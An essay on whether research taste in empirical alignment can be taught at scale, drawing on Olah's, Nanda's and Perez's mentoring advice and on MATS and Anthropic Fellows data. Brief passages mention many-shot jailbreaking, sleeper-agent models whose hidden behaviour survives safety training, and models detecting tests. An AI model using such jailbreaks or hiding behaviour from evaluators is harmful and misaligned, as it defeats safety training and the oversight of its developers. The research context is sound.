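# Whether research taste can be taught at scale: the views of empirical alignment mentors

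## What research taste is and why it is slow to learn

Research taste is the judgment researchers use to decide which problem to take up, which experiment to run next, and when to drop a line of work, when nobody yet knows the right answer. Scientists in many fields use the term. In AI safety, taste has become a practical concern, especially in empirical alignment research, which runs experiments on existing models to learn how to make AI systems behave as intended. Newcomers want to enter the field faster than senior people can train them. Applications to MATS, a program that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and reported that technical organizations lack senior people to supervise juniors.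 Each senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality of supervision drops. The same report described taste as perhaps "the most essential and elusive skill to cultivate".

The shortage of research taste is manageable if many juniors can learn it quickly from one mentor. But if each person needs years to develop it, more fellowship places will mostly produce people who can run experiments but need someone else to choose them.

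Ethan Perez of Anthropic supervises many junior researchers at once and pushes them to run fast experiments. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped create mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. He thinks taste is probably the hardest research skill to develop. Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has worked with about 60 MATS participants, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda* page. Nanda largely shares Olah's view of taste, though their views are not quite independent, because Olah hired Nanda into Anthropic's interpretability team in its early days.

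### A narrow meaning and a broad one

*Research Taste Exercises* (Olah, 2021) defines taste roughly as the ability to choose good problems. In an interview the same year, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah broadened this slightly to include choosing a good approach to a problem. The interview contrasts taste with technique, or execution, which means skill with pipettes in a chemistry lab and training models and programming well in machine learning.

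Nanda uses the word "taste" much more broadly, to mean what guides every open-ended decision in a project. These decisions include which problem to choose, whether an odd result deserves a closer look, whether an experiment will settle anything, and which claim a paper should rest on. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that people wrongly think taste is only about choosing the project.

Nanda defines research taste broadly because he thinks all research decisions draw on the same knowledge of the field, so getting better at one kind often makes a person better at the others. If he is right, a junior researcher who spends months on quick experiments is also indirectly learning to choose problems, rather than only learning to run experiments. This is his opinion from experience, and he does not compare researchers trained in different ways.

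Other uses of the term differ even more. MATS Research counts scoping a project and setting priorities without constant guidance as part of taste. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure taste in language models, uses the word to mean skill at selecting experiments. It credits that usage to both Olah and Nanda, although Olah's short definition mentions only problems.

So part of the dispute is about what "taste" means. A mentor who says taste can be taught within a fellowship and one who says it takes years can both be right if the first is thinking of choosing the next experiment and the second of choosing the next research direction. Nanda calls judgment about a specific experiment or how to read a result "tactical taste", and judgment about which problem or direction to pursue "strategic taste".

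### Three verdicts a year

Olah and Nanda both say research taste is slow to learn because feedback is slow. People improve their judgment by making a decision, seeing how it turned out and adjusting. With code this takes minutes, because you can run the program and see whether it works. Testing a research idea often takes months, because somebody has to build the experiment, find the bugs and work out whether the first exciting result was real. A researcher therefore finds out how only a few of their chosen ideas turned out each year. Olah estimates that anyone who brainstorms seriously has tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, so most of their judgments about ideas are never tested.

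Suppose each idea takes four months to test. A researcher testing one at a time would get through three a year and need ten years to test thirty. A mentor could score thirty ideas in an afternoon, though less reliably.

Even a fairly unreliable mentor can provide information about which ideas are good much faster than finishing projects can. Suppose, still for illustration, that half of all ideas are good, that a finished project always reveals whether its idea was good, and that the mentor answers only yes or no. Each finished project then yields one bit of information, while a rating that is right with probability p yields 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. At 70% accuracy that is about 0.12 bits, so thirty ratings provide as much information as about three and a half finished projects, which would take more than a year. At 60% accuracy, thirty ratings provide a little less information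 than one finished project, but still take only an afternoon.

Random error does surprisingly little harm, but the calculation holds only if the mentor's mistakes are independent across the list. If a mentor reliably dislikes a certain kind of good idea, a junior who sees thirty more ratings will only learn to dislike it too. People have begun to measure how much experienced researchers agree with one another. The results of finished projects are also imperfect evidence, because a project can fail through bad luck or clumsy execution even when the idea was sound. Nanda therefore tells researchers to ask, after each failure, which of these it was.

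The four months in the example may also be shrinking. Some teams at frontier AI companies told MATS Research that their working processes had "completely changed" in three years, and teams now hand whole software features to AI agents. Faster building shortens one part of the loop, but strategic taste depends on finding out whether a direction mattered to anyone, and faster building does much less to shorten that wait. The organizations interviewed expect to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and to put more weight on taste.

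### Cheap substitutes for a finished project

Olah's remedy is proxy feedback, which is lower in quality than the results of real experiments but far more plentiful. The note offers five exercises, and in the 80,000 Hours interview Olah described one as probably the most useful. In it, a junior researcher lists research ideas, asks a mentor they respect to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ratings they still disagree with after reflection. If they still disagree after the discussion, the experiment may be worth running. The mentor thus also helps the junior researcher choose which few ideas to test.

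Another exercise takes none of a mentor's time. When someone else publishes an idea a researcher once had, the researcher can compare the results with their own expectations. Olah concedes that being beaten to an idea is uncomfortable, but the other team has saved the researcher the work of running the experiment. The exercise works best if the researcher wrote down the idea and a guess at the outcome beforehand.

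The remaining exercises provide reasons more than scores. Olah suggests interviewing researchers about how they pick problems and how they see research more broadly. He also recommends reading the history of science, with Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* as a favorite, and asking why some scientists pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. Other exercises involve self-criticism, such as asking where your own taste, or that of the people around you, has been wrong in the last few years, and what the best case is for a neighboring school that works differently.

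Juniors can do three of these exercises alone, which helps because the field is short of mentors. The exercise Olah rates highest, however, needs a mentor. It takes only an afternoon to give one junior thirty ratings, but a mentor with thirty juniors has to find thirty afternoons.

None of this works for someone who has not done any research. Olah warns against trying to pick the perfect problem before doing hands-on work: "You can’t have research taste in a vacuum." Taste requires theoretical knowledge and what Olah calls research intimacy, the familiarity that comes from working with the material. To build it, Olah suggests helping with somebody else's project without leading it, or doing short projects of one's own. Like Perez, Olah wants newcomers to run experiments early.

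Olah also worries about students who change their interests to suit an advisor. They end up with ideas designed as compromises and lose the chance to develop their own taste. Olah advises them to move elsewhere, or to adopt the group's interests for a while and try to exercise good taste within them. A fellow who spends a few months on a mentor's agenda is usually taking the second approach.

The evidence for the exercises is thin, as Olah acknowledges. He calls *Research Taste Exercises* a rough note, and says only that he believes such exercises improved his own taste and helped "the occasional person" he mentored or managed.

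### Training the intuition

Nanda rejects the idea that taste is mystical or innate. Talent plays an important role, in Nanda's view, but people mostly learn taste, and they can learn it faster by going about it well. It has four components:

- Intuition is the quick feeling that a result is promising or that a direction is a rabbit hole.
- A conceptual framework is explicit knowledge of the field. In interpretability this includes how a language model processes text and what each standard technique can and cannot show.
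- The strategic picture is a sense of which problems matter, what others have tried and what would count as new.
- Conviction is the confidence that keeps a person going through setbacks.

The components of research taste are learned in different ways. Frameworks and the strategic picture can come from papers, existing teaching materials and conversations with experts, so a program can teach a fair amount of them to a large group. Intuition needs repeated exposure with feedback. Conviction is more a matter of temperament, and it is risky because novices tend to become confident well before they become accurate. Nanda has mentored many people who arrived too attached to flawed ideas, and found that it helped them a lot to see a few of those ideas fail.

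Nanda compares the researcher to a neural network in training. Both improve by seeing examples, but a researcher sees very few, and can either look for more or learn more from each. Doing one's own research is like reinforcement learning, which is slow trial and error with an occasional reward. A mentor's answers are like labeled data, because they provide the correct response at once. Published papers also provide examples, but a biased sample of them, since failed projects seldom become papers. Nanda suggests reading a paper's introduction, then guessing the methods and main results before reading on.

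Nanda's advice to predict what a mentor will say rests on the same idea. Before a meeting, the junior writes down their questions and the answers they expect. When the mentor gives a different answer, the junior asks why, then paraphrases the reasoning until the mentor confirms they have understood it. Perez, too, tells juniors to build a model of their mentor. The method suits a field with few mentors unusually well, because the mentor was going to answer the question anyway and the extra learning comes mostly from the junior's effort.

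But how fast taste improves still depends on how long feedback takes. Tactical taste improves fastest, because researchers can learn from a plot or a small experiment within minutes or days. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda said feedback takes weeks or perhaps months for a direction within a project, and months for the project itself. Elsewhere Nanda says strategic feedback can take years. Nanda advises beginners not to worry about taste yet, but to learn to code and run experiments, and to get ideas from a mentor or by extending an existing paper. Nanda's guide for newcomers, also from 2025, lists coming up with good ideas among the slowest skills to learn and describes it as the core of research taste. So in practice, Nanda's use of the term is closer to Olah's narrow meaning than the broad definition suggests.

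Junior researchers can do good work with a mentor's ideas, which makes it hard to tell whether they have learned to do without them. Nanda takes on eight MATS participants about every six months, puts them in pairs and meets each pair for ninety minutes a week, or six hours a week in total. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that this is enough because taste takes so little time to use. A mentor has no time to write the juniors' code but can quickly tell them which experiment to drop. But a pair can write a good paper by relying on the mentor's taste without acquiring it, and the paper will look much the same as if they had.

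Selection also makes it harder to tell how much taste MATS graduates learned in the program, because some of the judgment they show was there when they applied. In a 2025 call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda listed good taste among the qualities he sought and planned to cut about 32 candidates to about eight after a five-week trial. MATS now gives applicants to its empirical track standardized assessments of research taste.

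### When the mentor is wrong

Some people doubt that a mentor's ratings are worth copying. When Olah first shared the exercises on Twitter, the machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy replied that most of the errors in Szegedy's research came from listening to the criticisms of respected mentors, and that everybody had at first dismissed Szegedy's best work as useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov went further and advised junior researchers not to listen to their advisors at all. Gorbunov argued that established researchers have their own agendas and that graduate school is the one place where a person can fail as often as necessary. Gorbunov acknowledged that junior researchers could take this advice as a reason to ignore Gorbunov too.

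Olah included both replies in the note and answered Szegedy's. Olah wrote that there is a lot of truth in it, but "beware survivorship bias", because the people who ignored their mentors and got nowhere are rarely around to give advice. Researchers also differ in maturity, and Olah suspects that many PhD students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start, while others would thrive.

That is a fair answer to the advice, but it does not resolve the worry. Szegedy's recollections leave out the ideas that mentors rightly talked people out of, and one would need to count those to know whether mentors are good judges. Yet the pattern Szegedy describes, in which mentors undervalue ideas that defy conventional wisdom, is the kind of consistent error that more ratings cannot correct. Olah's own career fits this pattern rather well. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah compared research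 to a market in which one can win by backing what others undervalue. Olah also described trying to understand neural networks as a big bet that most people were not making, so a junior researcher who proposed it might have received many low ratings.

Africa (2026), by contrast, recalls in *Taste = saying things that are obvious* resisting a direction on "more than a few projects" and later finding that it was the important thing. Africa's example of high taste is the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whose suggestions often changed how Africa thought about a problem. These memories are as selective as Szegedy's, and the two sets of anecdotes do not establish how often mentors are right.

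Even an expert can take a long time to learn whether a strategic choice was right, as Nanda's own record shows. Nanda was once very excited about completely reverse-engineering neural networks, but by September 2025 considered that dream "basically doomed". Nanda also described a run of incremental papers on sparse autoencoders, some of them Nanda's own, as a fad. Sparse autoencoders are a tool for breaking a network's activity into interpretable pieces. That December, Nanda's team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which urged researchers to take a more practical approach and seek empirical feedback on proxy tasks. A junior researcher who had learned to predict Nanda's ratings perfectly a few years earlier would have absorbed preferences that Nanda has since given up.

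They would not have wasted the time entirely, since according to the same post, interpretability researchers' skills and tastes transfer well to neglected problems outside the classic form of the field. That is the team's judgment of its own people, and Nanda had warned earlier in the year that taste often translates poorly from other fields. Still, the finding is roughly what one would expect if tactical taste survives a change of direction, while strategic taste has to wait until it is clear whether the new direction worked.

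## How Ethan Perez supervises many junior researchers

Ethan Perez is a research lead at Anthropic who also supervises people outside the company, many of them through MATS and other fellowships. His *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) collects advice he had given collaborators or used himself. Together, the tips amount to a system in which a junior researcher gets a new result almost every day and the mentor spends little time on each person.

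Perez wrote them for highly experimental work on large language models, such as testing whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. He explicitly excludes interpretability, the field Olah and Nanda know best, so these mentors may disagree partly because they do different kinds of research.

### What Perez looks for

Perez gives rough weights to the skills he sees in strong collaborators:

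| Skill | Weight | Someone who does it well |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation speed | 45% | discusses an idea with Perez one day and reports the next day whether it worked |
| Getting things to work | 25% | finds out why a method is failing, fixes it, and chooses good next steps between meetings |
| Day-to-day direction | 10% | runs the right version of an experiment the first time |
| High-level direction | 10% | works out which research directions matter, from their own thinking or by filtering other people's ideas |
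| Communication | 5% | sends messages and plots that take very little time to understand |
| Other | 5% | helps teammates, takes feedback well, points out what could go better |

The first two rows make up what Perez calls getting ideas to work quickly, which accounts for 70% of the total. Perez counts a good deal of tactical taste as execution. Getting things to work includes predicting which of several quick ideas will succeed, and speed includes designing the smallest experiment that would test an idea. Strategic taste falls under high-level direction, which gets only 10%. Perez gives direction-setting even less weight for people on their first research project, because he has often scoped the project himself.

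### From a chat message to an overnight run

Perez borrows a principle from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, which is to reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate. In practice, researchers try the cheapest version of an idea first and move to a more expensive one only when they need to. For getting a model to do something new, Perez recommends this order, and wants a very strong reason for skipping a step:

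1. Send 10 to 100 messages to various models in a chat window, and rewrite the prompt as mistakes appear.
2. Add one to ten handwritten examples of the desired behavior to the prompt.
3. Find a source of labeled data and put as many examples as possible into the prompt.
4. Use best-of-N sampling, which means generating N answers and keeping the one that a classifier or another scoring model rates highest.
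5. Finetune the model, which means training it further on examples.
6. Use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. Perez generally treats this as a last resort, because the experiments take longer, use more computing power and need more complicated code.

The early steps can give a researcher much of the information that the later ones would. Best-of-N sampling, for example, shows what high-reward answers look like without any training. If a model gives a good answer 5% of the time, a hundred independent samples will include at least one more than 99% of the time, though the classifier still has to recognize it. If the highest-scoring answers are nonsense, the reward is faulty, and the researcher learns this before writing any reinforcement learning code. Perez estimates that this kind of care can yield at least ten times as much information per unit of time.

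Once a project is under way, Perez wants any experiment that people run often to finish within about 16 hours. A junior researcher can then start it in the evening, read the results in the morning and spend the day building the next one. If a job takes longer, Perez suggests a smaller model, shorter outputs or fewer test questions. He considers 1,000 questions pretty safe and 300 about the minimum. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 2.9 with 300. Both are precise enough to detect the large effects that researchers look for in most early experiments.

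A fellow who gets one result per working day has about sixty after twelve weeks. A researcher who learns only from finished projects, at four months each, would need twenty years to get that many. Most of the sixty results concern methods and prompts, and few show whether the project was worth doing, but they give the fellow a lot of practice at choosing the next experiment.

In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, Hughes and Perez (2025) distinguish two modes of work. In "de-risk mode", researchers use rough notebooks to find out quickly whether an idea is promising. In "extended project mode", they add code review and testing, because a bug could invalidate weeks of results. Perez spends about 75% of his time in de-risk mode. He used about 50 lines of code for his first test of many-shot jailbreaking, which overcomes a model's safety training by filling the prompt with examples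 of bad behavior.

Nanda agrees with Perez, at least on execution. He commented under the post that he had shared it with his own mentees, and that being able to get things done fast was "super important". He added that the time between experiments in interpretability is often only minutes or even seconds.

### Eleven hours a week

Most of Perez's supervision norms move work from the mentor to the junior. On each full day of work, the junior posts a short update in the project's Slack channel saying what they last did, what they will do next and what is slowing them down. Perez skims the updates to catch people who are stuck or spending time on the wrong thing, but he might take a week to reply, or not reply at all. Juniors should include all the details needed to interpret a result, because if one is missing, they may wait another 12 hours or more until Perez next looks.

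Juniors present slides at the weekly project meeting, with plots, questions and a prioritized list of proposed next steps. Perez reasons that supervisors find it easier to rank a list of steps than to invent one, especially since they know the details of the project less well. The list also trains juniors, because each week they commit to a view about what to do next and then hear where a more experienced researcher disagrees. This is close to Nanda's advice to predict the mentor's answer before a meeting. Ideally, the junior's proposals are better than Perez's own and he simply approves them.

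Anyone can book an extra call at any time. Perez also asks everyone to book a one-to-one every four weeks, even if they have nothing to discuss, because some problems do not come up in a group. Full-time collaborators hold at least one more meeting a week without him.

Perez says only that he is "involved in a lot of projects", so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose a mentor has 24 people on eight projects. Spending an hour a week on each project takes eight hours a week. Half an hour with each person every four weeks adds an average of 24 × 0.5 ÷ 4 = 3 hours. The total is 11 hours a week, or 27.5 minutes per person.

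That saves less time than it sounds. MATS mentors by default meet each participant for 30 minutes a week, according to *What I like about MATS and research management*, so 24 people would take 12 hours. But with three people sharing each project meeting, each junior spends an average of 67.5 minutes a week with the mentor. Nanda, whose mentees share meetings in pairs, spends 45 minutes per person. Sharing meetings stretches a mentor's time more than shortening them does.

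The budget also leaves out the time spent reading updates and taking extra calls. Reading 24 updates a day at a minute each would take two hours a week. If everyone booked an extra half-hour call every week, the total would rise from 11 hours to 23. Perez encourages people to book freely and says they almost never book too much. One of his fellows commented under the tips that collaborators "routinely underbook meetings". The arrangement is workable partly because juniors do not use all the help on offer.

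Other people also do some of the mentoring. MATS employs research managers who support participants one-to-one, and Anthropic's mentors now run a joint stream where some projects have more than one supervisor. Hughes and Perez also released shared code and example projects for MATS participants working with several Anthropic mentors, so newcomers do not each have to work out how to set up an experiment. Without this support, a mentor who copied Perez's meeting schedule would probably find 24 people much harder to manage.

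### Six to eighteen months

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez claims that most people can become good or even great by these criteria if they work at it for 6 to 18 months. He puts more weight on deliberate practice than on talent, which he does not think is the main obstacle for many of them. His main example is himself. About six months into research, he was still bad at some of these skills, including implementation speed, and he improved a lot with practice.

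He also says that there are often many reasonable ideas to try and no way to tell which will work, so the fifth or the twentieth may be the first to succeed. In his view, people who run more experiments get more successes, which keeps them motivated, and they get better at choosing the right experiment the first time.

Perez's figure of 6 to 18 months applies to a list of criteria on which strategic taste counts for a tenth, so somebody could become very good by his standards while still relying on a mentor for direction. He calls some of the criteria a really high bar, and says he only recently began to meet them himself, after five years of research. He also says the tips leave out project selection, which he considers important but separate. None of this contradicts Olah, who thinks choosing good problems is the slow part.

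The phrase "most people" also needs some care, because Perez's experience comes largely from collaborators who had already passed a selection process. He gives no figures for how many reached the standard or how long they took. His claim is an experienced mentor's estimate, and it is plausible for tactical skills, where feedback comes daily.

Accounts from people he supervised fit this reading. James Chua, a machine learning engineer with no publications, joined Perez's MATS stream in June 2023 and worked on the project until about March 2024. *My MATS Summer 2023 experience* describes how Chua learned to do the minimal thing that would change his beliefs the most. For instance, Perez suggested putting examples in a prompt as a quick substitute for finetuning. By the end, Chua had "a distilled model of Ethan's feedback" in his head, so he knew what kind of experiments Perez was looking for.

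That took about nine months, within Perez's range, and Chua is describing tactical taste. He credits a different researcher, Miles Turpin, with teaching him what kind of alignment research other researchers find interesting and impactful, which is closer to strategic taste. Turpin was a collaborator who also mentored the team.

Dan Valentine, who later joined Anthropic, remembers more guidance on direction. In a testimonial on MATS's *Dan Valentine* page, he says Perez spent a lot of time discussing the team's research, gave great advice on direction, and got them access to more models and computing power. Chua went on to work under the researcher Owain Evans, and John Hughes, another mentee from the same summer, was still working with Perez in 2025, according to *Tips On Empirical Research Slides* (Chua and Hughes, 2025). All three did well, and people who struggled are less likely to write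 about it. That summer's MATS cohort had 60 participants and 15 mentors, an average of four participants per mentor, so these accounts are limited evidence of how the method works with 24.

### Choosing projects without strong intuitions

In an April 2024 interview, *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez said he sometimes works top-down, starting from a problem and looking for an approach. At other times he works bottom-up, noticing that something seems to work, pursuing it, and figuring out along the way which problem it might help with.

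His example is situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested. Perez knew that people in the field cared about it, but had not ranked it against other topics. He woke up with an idea for a question to ask a model, tried it, and got an interesting answer. Such a trial takes a few hours at most, so he loses little time if the direction proves unimportant.

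One interviewer wondered whether this works only for someone with good intuitions about alignment. "I don't think I have particularly strong or great alignment intuitions," Perez replied. He knows broadly which areas people consider relevant, and thinks many of them need experiments more than discussion. He said being at Anthropic helps because the people around him are drawn to interesting problems. Before committing to a project, he often writes a two-page plan and sends it to people whose judgment he respects. The most useful response is often that the project would not matter much even if it succeeded.

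So Perez gets some of his strategic taste from other people. That is encouraging for junior researchers, because it means they can be productive without working out what matters alone, but they need good people to ask. Perez said the pure bottom-up approach will probably work less well for them unless a mentor gives them a good direction or feedback on their own direction.

He also said that quick experiments cannot guide some work. Before the project on sleeper agents, which are models with hidden behavior that survives safety training, Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about what kind of misbehaving model would be worth building. An experiment could not have answered that question, because Hubinger was unsure what would be scientifically interesting.

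The current Anthropic stream does much of this. According to MATS's *Anthropic* page, mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows have about a week to try them out before stating their preferences. Fellows can also pitch their own ideas. Most fellows probably get some practice comparing projects but much less inventing them, and they have little time to learn whether their comparisons were right.

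Perez's approach has also spread beyond his mentees. MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, lists his case for bottom-up research as recommended reading in a course on designing fast experimental loops.

### Ideas or execution

One commenter on the interview strongly disagreed with Perez's way of choosing projects. They summarized it as starting from whatever seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about, and called this "a recipe for very mediocre projects". They argued that such projects would reliably produce publications, but that someone else would probably have done something similar anyway.

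Perez answered that people who do not like his research should not take his advice on choosing projects. He thinks too few people are working on some promising research agendas, and that a person who executes quickly and well can, for example, double the amount of good work on one of them. He agreed that working on existing agendas is the wrong approach if they are poor or already get more work than they deserve. He also said that he sometimes starts from the problem, as with sleeper agents.

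Perez traced the disagreement to whether alignment lacks ideas or execution, and recommended *Credit Assignment Deep Learning* (Dettmers, 2017) for thinking about that question. Dettmers uses thought experiments to argue that ideas, communication and implementation each deserve a third of the credit for a field's impact, because none of them achieves anything without the others. Each third is then split among the people who do that kind of work. If one person has all the ideas and a thousand people implement them, the person with the ideas gets 1/3 of the credit and each implementer gets 1/3000.

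By that rule, a newcomer should do whatever is scarce. The rule helps if good agendas lack people to work on them, but it depends on the ideas being worth implementing, which the commenter doubted. If a project has no effect, a third of the credit for it is worth nothing, even if few people were available to do it.

Perez has a better answer to the objection that someone else would have done the work. In the tips, he tells juniors that others almost never beat them to a result, because so few people in alignment work on the same problem. If that is true, most of their projects would not have happened without them, at least not soon. This argument was more convincing in early 2024 than it is now, after years of rapid growth in the number of people trying to enter the field.

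It is hard to settle the rest by looking at how well Perez trains people. Somebody has to judge whether the existing agendas are good, which takes strategic taste. A junior researcher who lacks it cannot tell whether Perez's advice applies to them, and has to trust a mentor on that too.

### When agents write the code

Perez chose his weights in February 2024, when a junior who could turn an idea into a result by the next day was impressive. AI agents have since made that much easier. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* (2026) describes a good day as having an idea, handing it to an agent that runs the whole experiment on a rented processor, and reading the agent's report a short while later. Several of these loops can run in parallel, so it is less clear why implementation speed should still count for 45%.

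Agents can also make some of the research choices. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' strongest methods reduced the failures significantly. But people had already chosen which failures to work on, and public benchmarks already measured them, so the agents could quickly find out whether a method worked.

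Dettmers's rule implies that ideas should get more credit as implementation becomes easier. Perez's published advice only partly addresses this. Hughes and Perez already described AI coding tools as essential in January 2025, and treated them as a way to run more experiments. The Anthropic stream is still looking for "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly", although a fellow might now do this by directing agents. Some of what Perez counts as speed still matters when agents write the code, such as designing a minimal experiment and noticing when a project has slowed down. Even if an agent writes the code in minutes, a training run may still take hours.

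The objection seems right about the 45%, but much weaker against the rest of the system. If a junior can bring ten times as many results to the same weekly hour, it matters more that they pick out the important ones and rank the next steps. The results also have to be checked, and the researcher who runs the parallel loops says reviewing the agents' work now takes the most time.

Faster experiments could also speed up learning, since a junior would see more results in the same few months. A junior who predicts each result, reads it closely and chooses the next experiment gets more practice than Perez's mentees did in 2023. But if the agent does those things too, the junior may finish the fellowship with a good paper and very little practice in judgment.

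## What fellowship programs show about mentoring at scale

The Anthropic Fellows Program is the closest thing to a large trial of Perez's kind of mentoring, and he is one of its mentors. Anthropic announced it as a six-month pilot, starting in March 2025, in which 10 to 15 people would do AI safety research. Ideally, each would write a paper as first or joint first author. Mentors would suggest projects, hold weekly research meetings and answer questions on Slack. The program now runs four-month cohorts several times a year, and Anthropic says more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. Applicants do not need a PhD, a publication or experience in machine learning.

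### Papers and job offers

In a posting for cohorts starting in July 2026, Anthropic wrote that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives the 80% figure for the first cohort alone. Anthropic later narrowed its wording to "one of our earlier cohorts", which the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page reprints. In the current totals, over 65% of all fellows have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those from past cohorts have joined Anthropic.

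The two sets of figures measure different things, so the apparent decline may not be real. A fellow can produce a paper without publishing it, or receive an offer without accepting it. If 40% of fellows receive offers from Anthropic and one in eight of them says no, 35% join, even though the fellows are no worse than before. Hiring also depends on how many vacancies Anthropic has when a cohort ends.

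Recent fellows have also had less time to publish. If 80% of fellows eventually publish, but only 35% of the most recent third have done so yet, the overall rate would be 65%. The gap between earlier and recent cohorts is much larger at MATS. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that 62% of alumni whose last cohort was the sixth had published after about two years, compared with 14% of the ninth cohort after about six months.

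Anthropic's totals still don't rule out a real decline in the publication rate. Anthropic could show whether the rate fell by reporting it for each cohort at a fixed point, say twelve months after the cohort ended. But 65% of 200 fellows is 130 people with published work, while 80% of the first cohort is at most 12. Even if the rate has dropped somewhat, mentors can evidently help many newcomers produce publishable research.

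This is much weaker evidence about taste, because the mentors who pitch the projects have already ruled out most of the bad problems. One fellowship project produced TASTE, a benchmark for research judgment, but even in that case readers cannot tell from the finished paper how much of the choice of problem was the fellow's. Some MATS mentors also propose projects. Megan Kinniment gives fellows a list of possible projects and also lets them suggest their own, according to MATS's *Megan Kinniment* page.

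The arrangement works well for Anthropic. In a 2025 job posting, the company credited the Fellows program and similar collaborations with most of its Alignment Science team's recent papers and new hires. A senior researcher with more good ideas than time can have fellows test many more of them, whether or not the fellows learn to come up with such ideas themselves.

### How MATS grew

MATS has expanded mainly by adding mentors. In summer 2023 it had four fellows per mentor. By summer 2025 it had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, by Longterm Wiki's count, or 1.7 fellows per mentor. It now places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors per cohort, or 1.2 per mentor. Some groups are much larger, such as Nanda's group of eight, but typical MATS mentoring is closer to an apprenticeship than a class. MATS's results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when one person supervises 24.

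Many people are willing to mentor, but those whom MATS trusts to supervise others are scarce. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, wrote in a comment on his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the program was accepting 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026, down from all of them in summer 2022. In the post itself, he wrote that mentor applications were growing 2.2 times a year and deployed research talent only 1.25 times.

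MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows to rate their own improvement on a ten-point scale. The averages were 1.93 points for breadth of knowledge, 1.53 for depth of technical skill and 1.35 for research taste. Olah and Nanda would expect taste to improve the least in ten weeks. But the gaps are small, and someone with poor taste can't easily judge whether it has improved.

The newer data come from mentors. An unsigned analysis of MATS (2026) data, generated on 10 May 2026, covers their ratings of the sixth to ninth cohorts. The mean rating was 7.2 out of 10 in the sixth cohort, 7.3 in the seventh, 7.2 in the eighth and 7.5 in the ninth, so standards at least held up while MATS grew. The ratings cover domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but not taste. Adding a taste rating might not help much, since the four scores mostly rise and fall together,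 with a single overall impression accounting for 60% to 70% of the variation.

Fellows also write a research plan during the program, which reviewers score. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found little relationship between these scores, which one might expect to reflect taste, and other measures. The scores' correlation with mentors' ratings fell from 0.23 to 0.06 over three cohorts, and their correlation with later publication was about zero throughout.

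MATS alumni have done well by ordinary career measures. MATS reports that its 446 fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers, that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. An earlier MATS call for applicants gives the same percentages for people who finished before 2025. The founders are the most interesting group for this question because they had to pick a direction, which fellows often don't have to do.

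When MATS surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 32 of the 123 respondents said the program had improved their research or technical skill. That was the most common answer, but 30 mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The respondents were self-selected and, according to the analysis, probably more successful than average. A program can help someone's career in several ways without changing their judgment.

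### Selected, taught or lent

MATS and Anthropic may simply pick fellows who would have done well anyway, or they may teach them to do better research. Or fellows may rely on a mentor's taste for a few months, so that their work is good while the mentor is choosing it and gets worse afterward.

Selection must account for much of these programs' results. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made about 120 offers. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an evaluation specialist new to the field notes that 30% of surveyed MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen may well have entered alignment research without the program.

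MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* seems to point the other way. Everything measured in the application explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. MATS began using a standard coding test in winter 2023–24 at Perez's suggestion, and scores on it predict who gets in but not how mentors rate them afterward. However, these comparisons cover only admitted applicants. When nearly all of them can code well, differences in coding skill explain little about who does best, even if coding matters a great deal. The unexplained variation isn't a measure of teaching either, because it also includes luck, the project and how well mentor and fellow got on.

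To separate the effect of selection from the program's other effects, a program needs to know what happened to similar applicants it rejected. Thomas-Walters audited 17 talent programs, including MATS and the Anthropic Fellows, and found that none had published such a comparison. She proposes comparing applicants just above the admission cutoff with those just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. The ranking of applicants near the cutoff is probably close to arbitrary. She cites a senior researcher who later reassessed 60 juniors and found that the two strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

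Her proposed outcomes are working full-time on AI safety eighteen months later and, secondarily, publication. These would show whether the program made a difference, but not whether it taught taste, since a borrowed idea can lead to a paper and a job. For that, researchers would have to look at what former fellows choose once the mentor has gone. They could ask both groups for project proposals a year later and have experts grade them without knowing who wrote which. If the rejected applicants had received no similar mentoring, the explanations would predict different results:

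| Main explanation | Papers during the fellowship | Own proposals a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Both groups do about equally well | Both groups do about equally well |
| Lent taste | Fellows do better | Both groups do about equally well |
| Teaching | Fellows do better | Fellows do better |

Such a study is feasible. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, takes about 63 people in each group. MATS waitlisted about 63 applicants for summer 2026. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 250 people in each group, or four such waitlists. In practice MATS would need more people, because some would not reply and others would join another fellowship.

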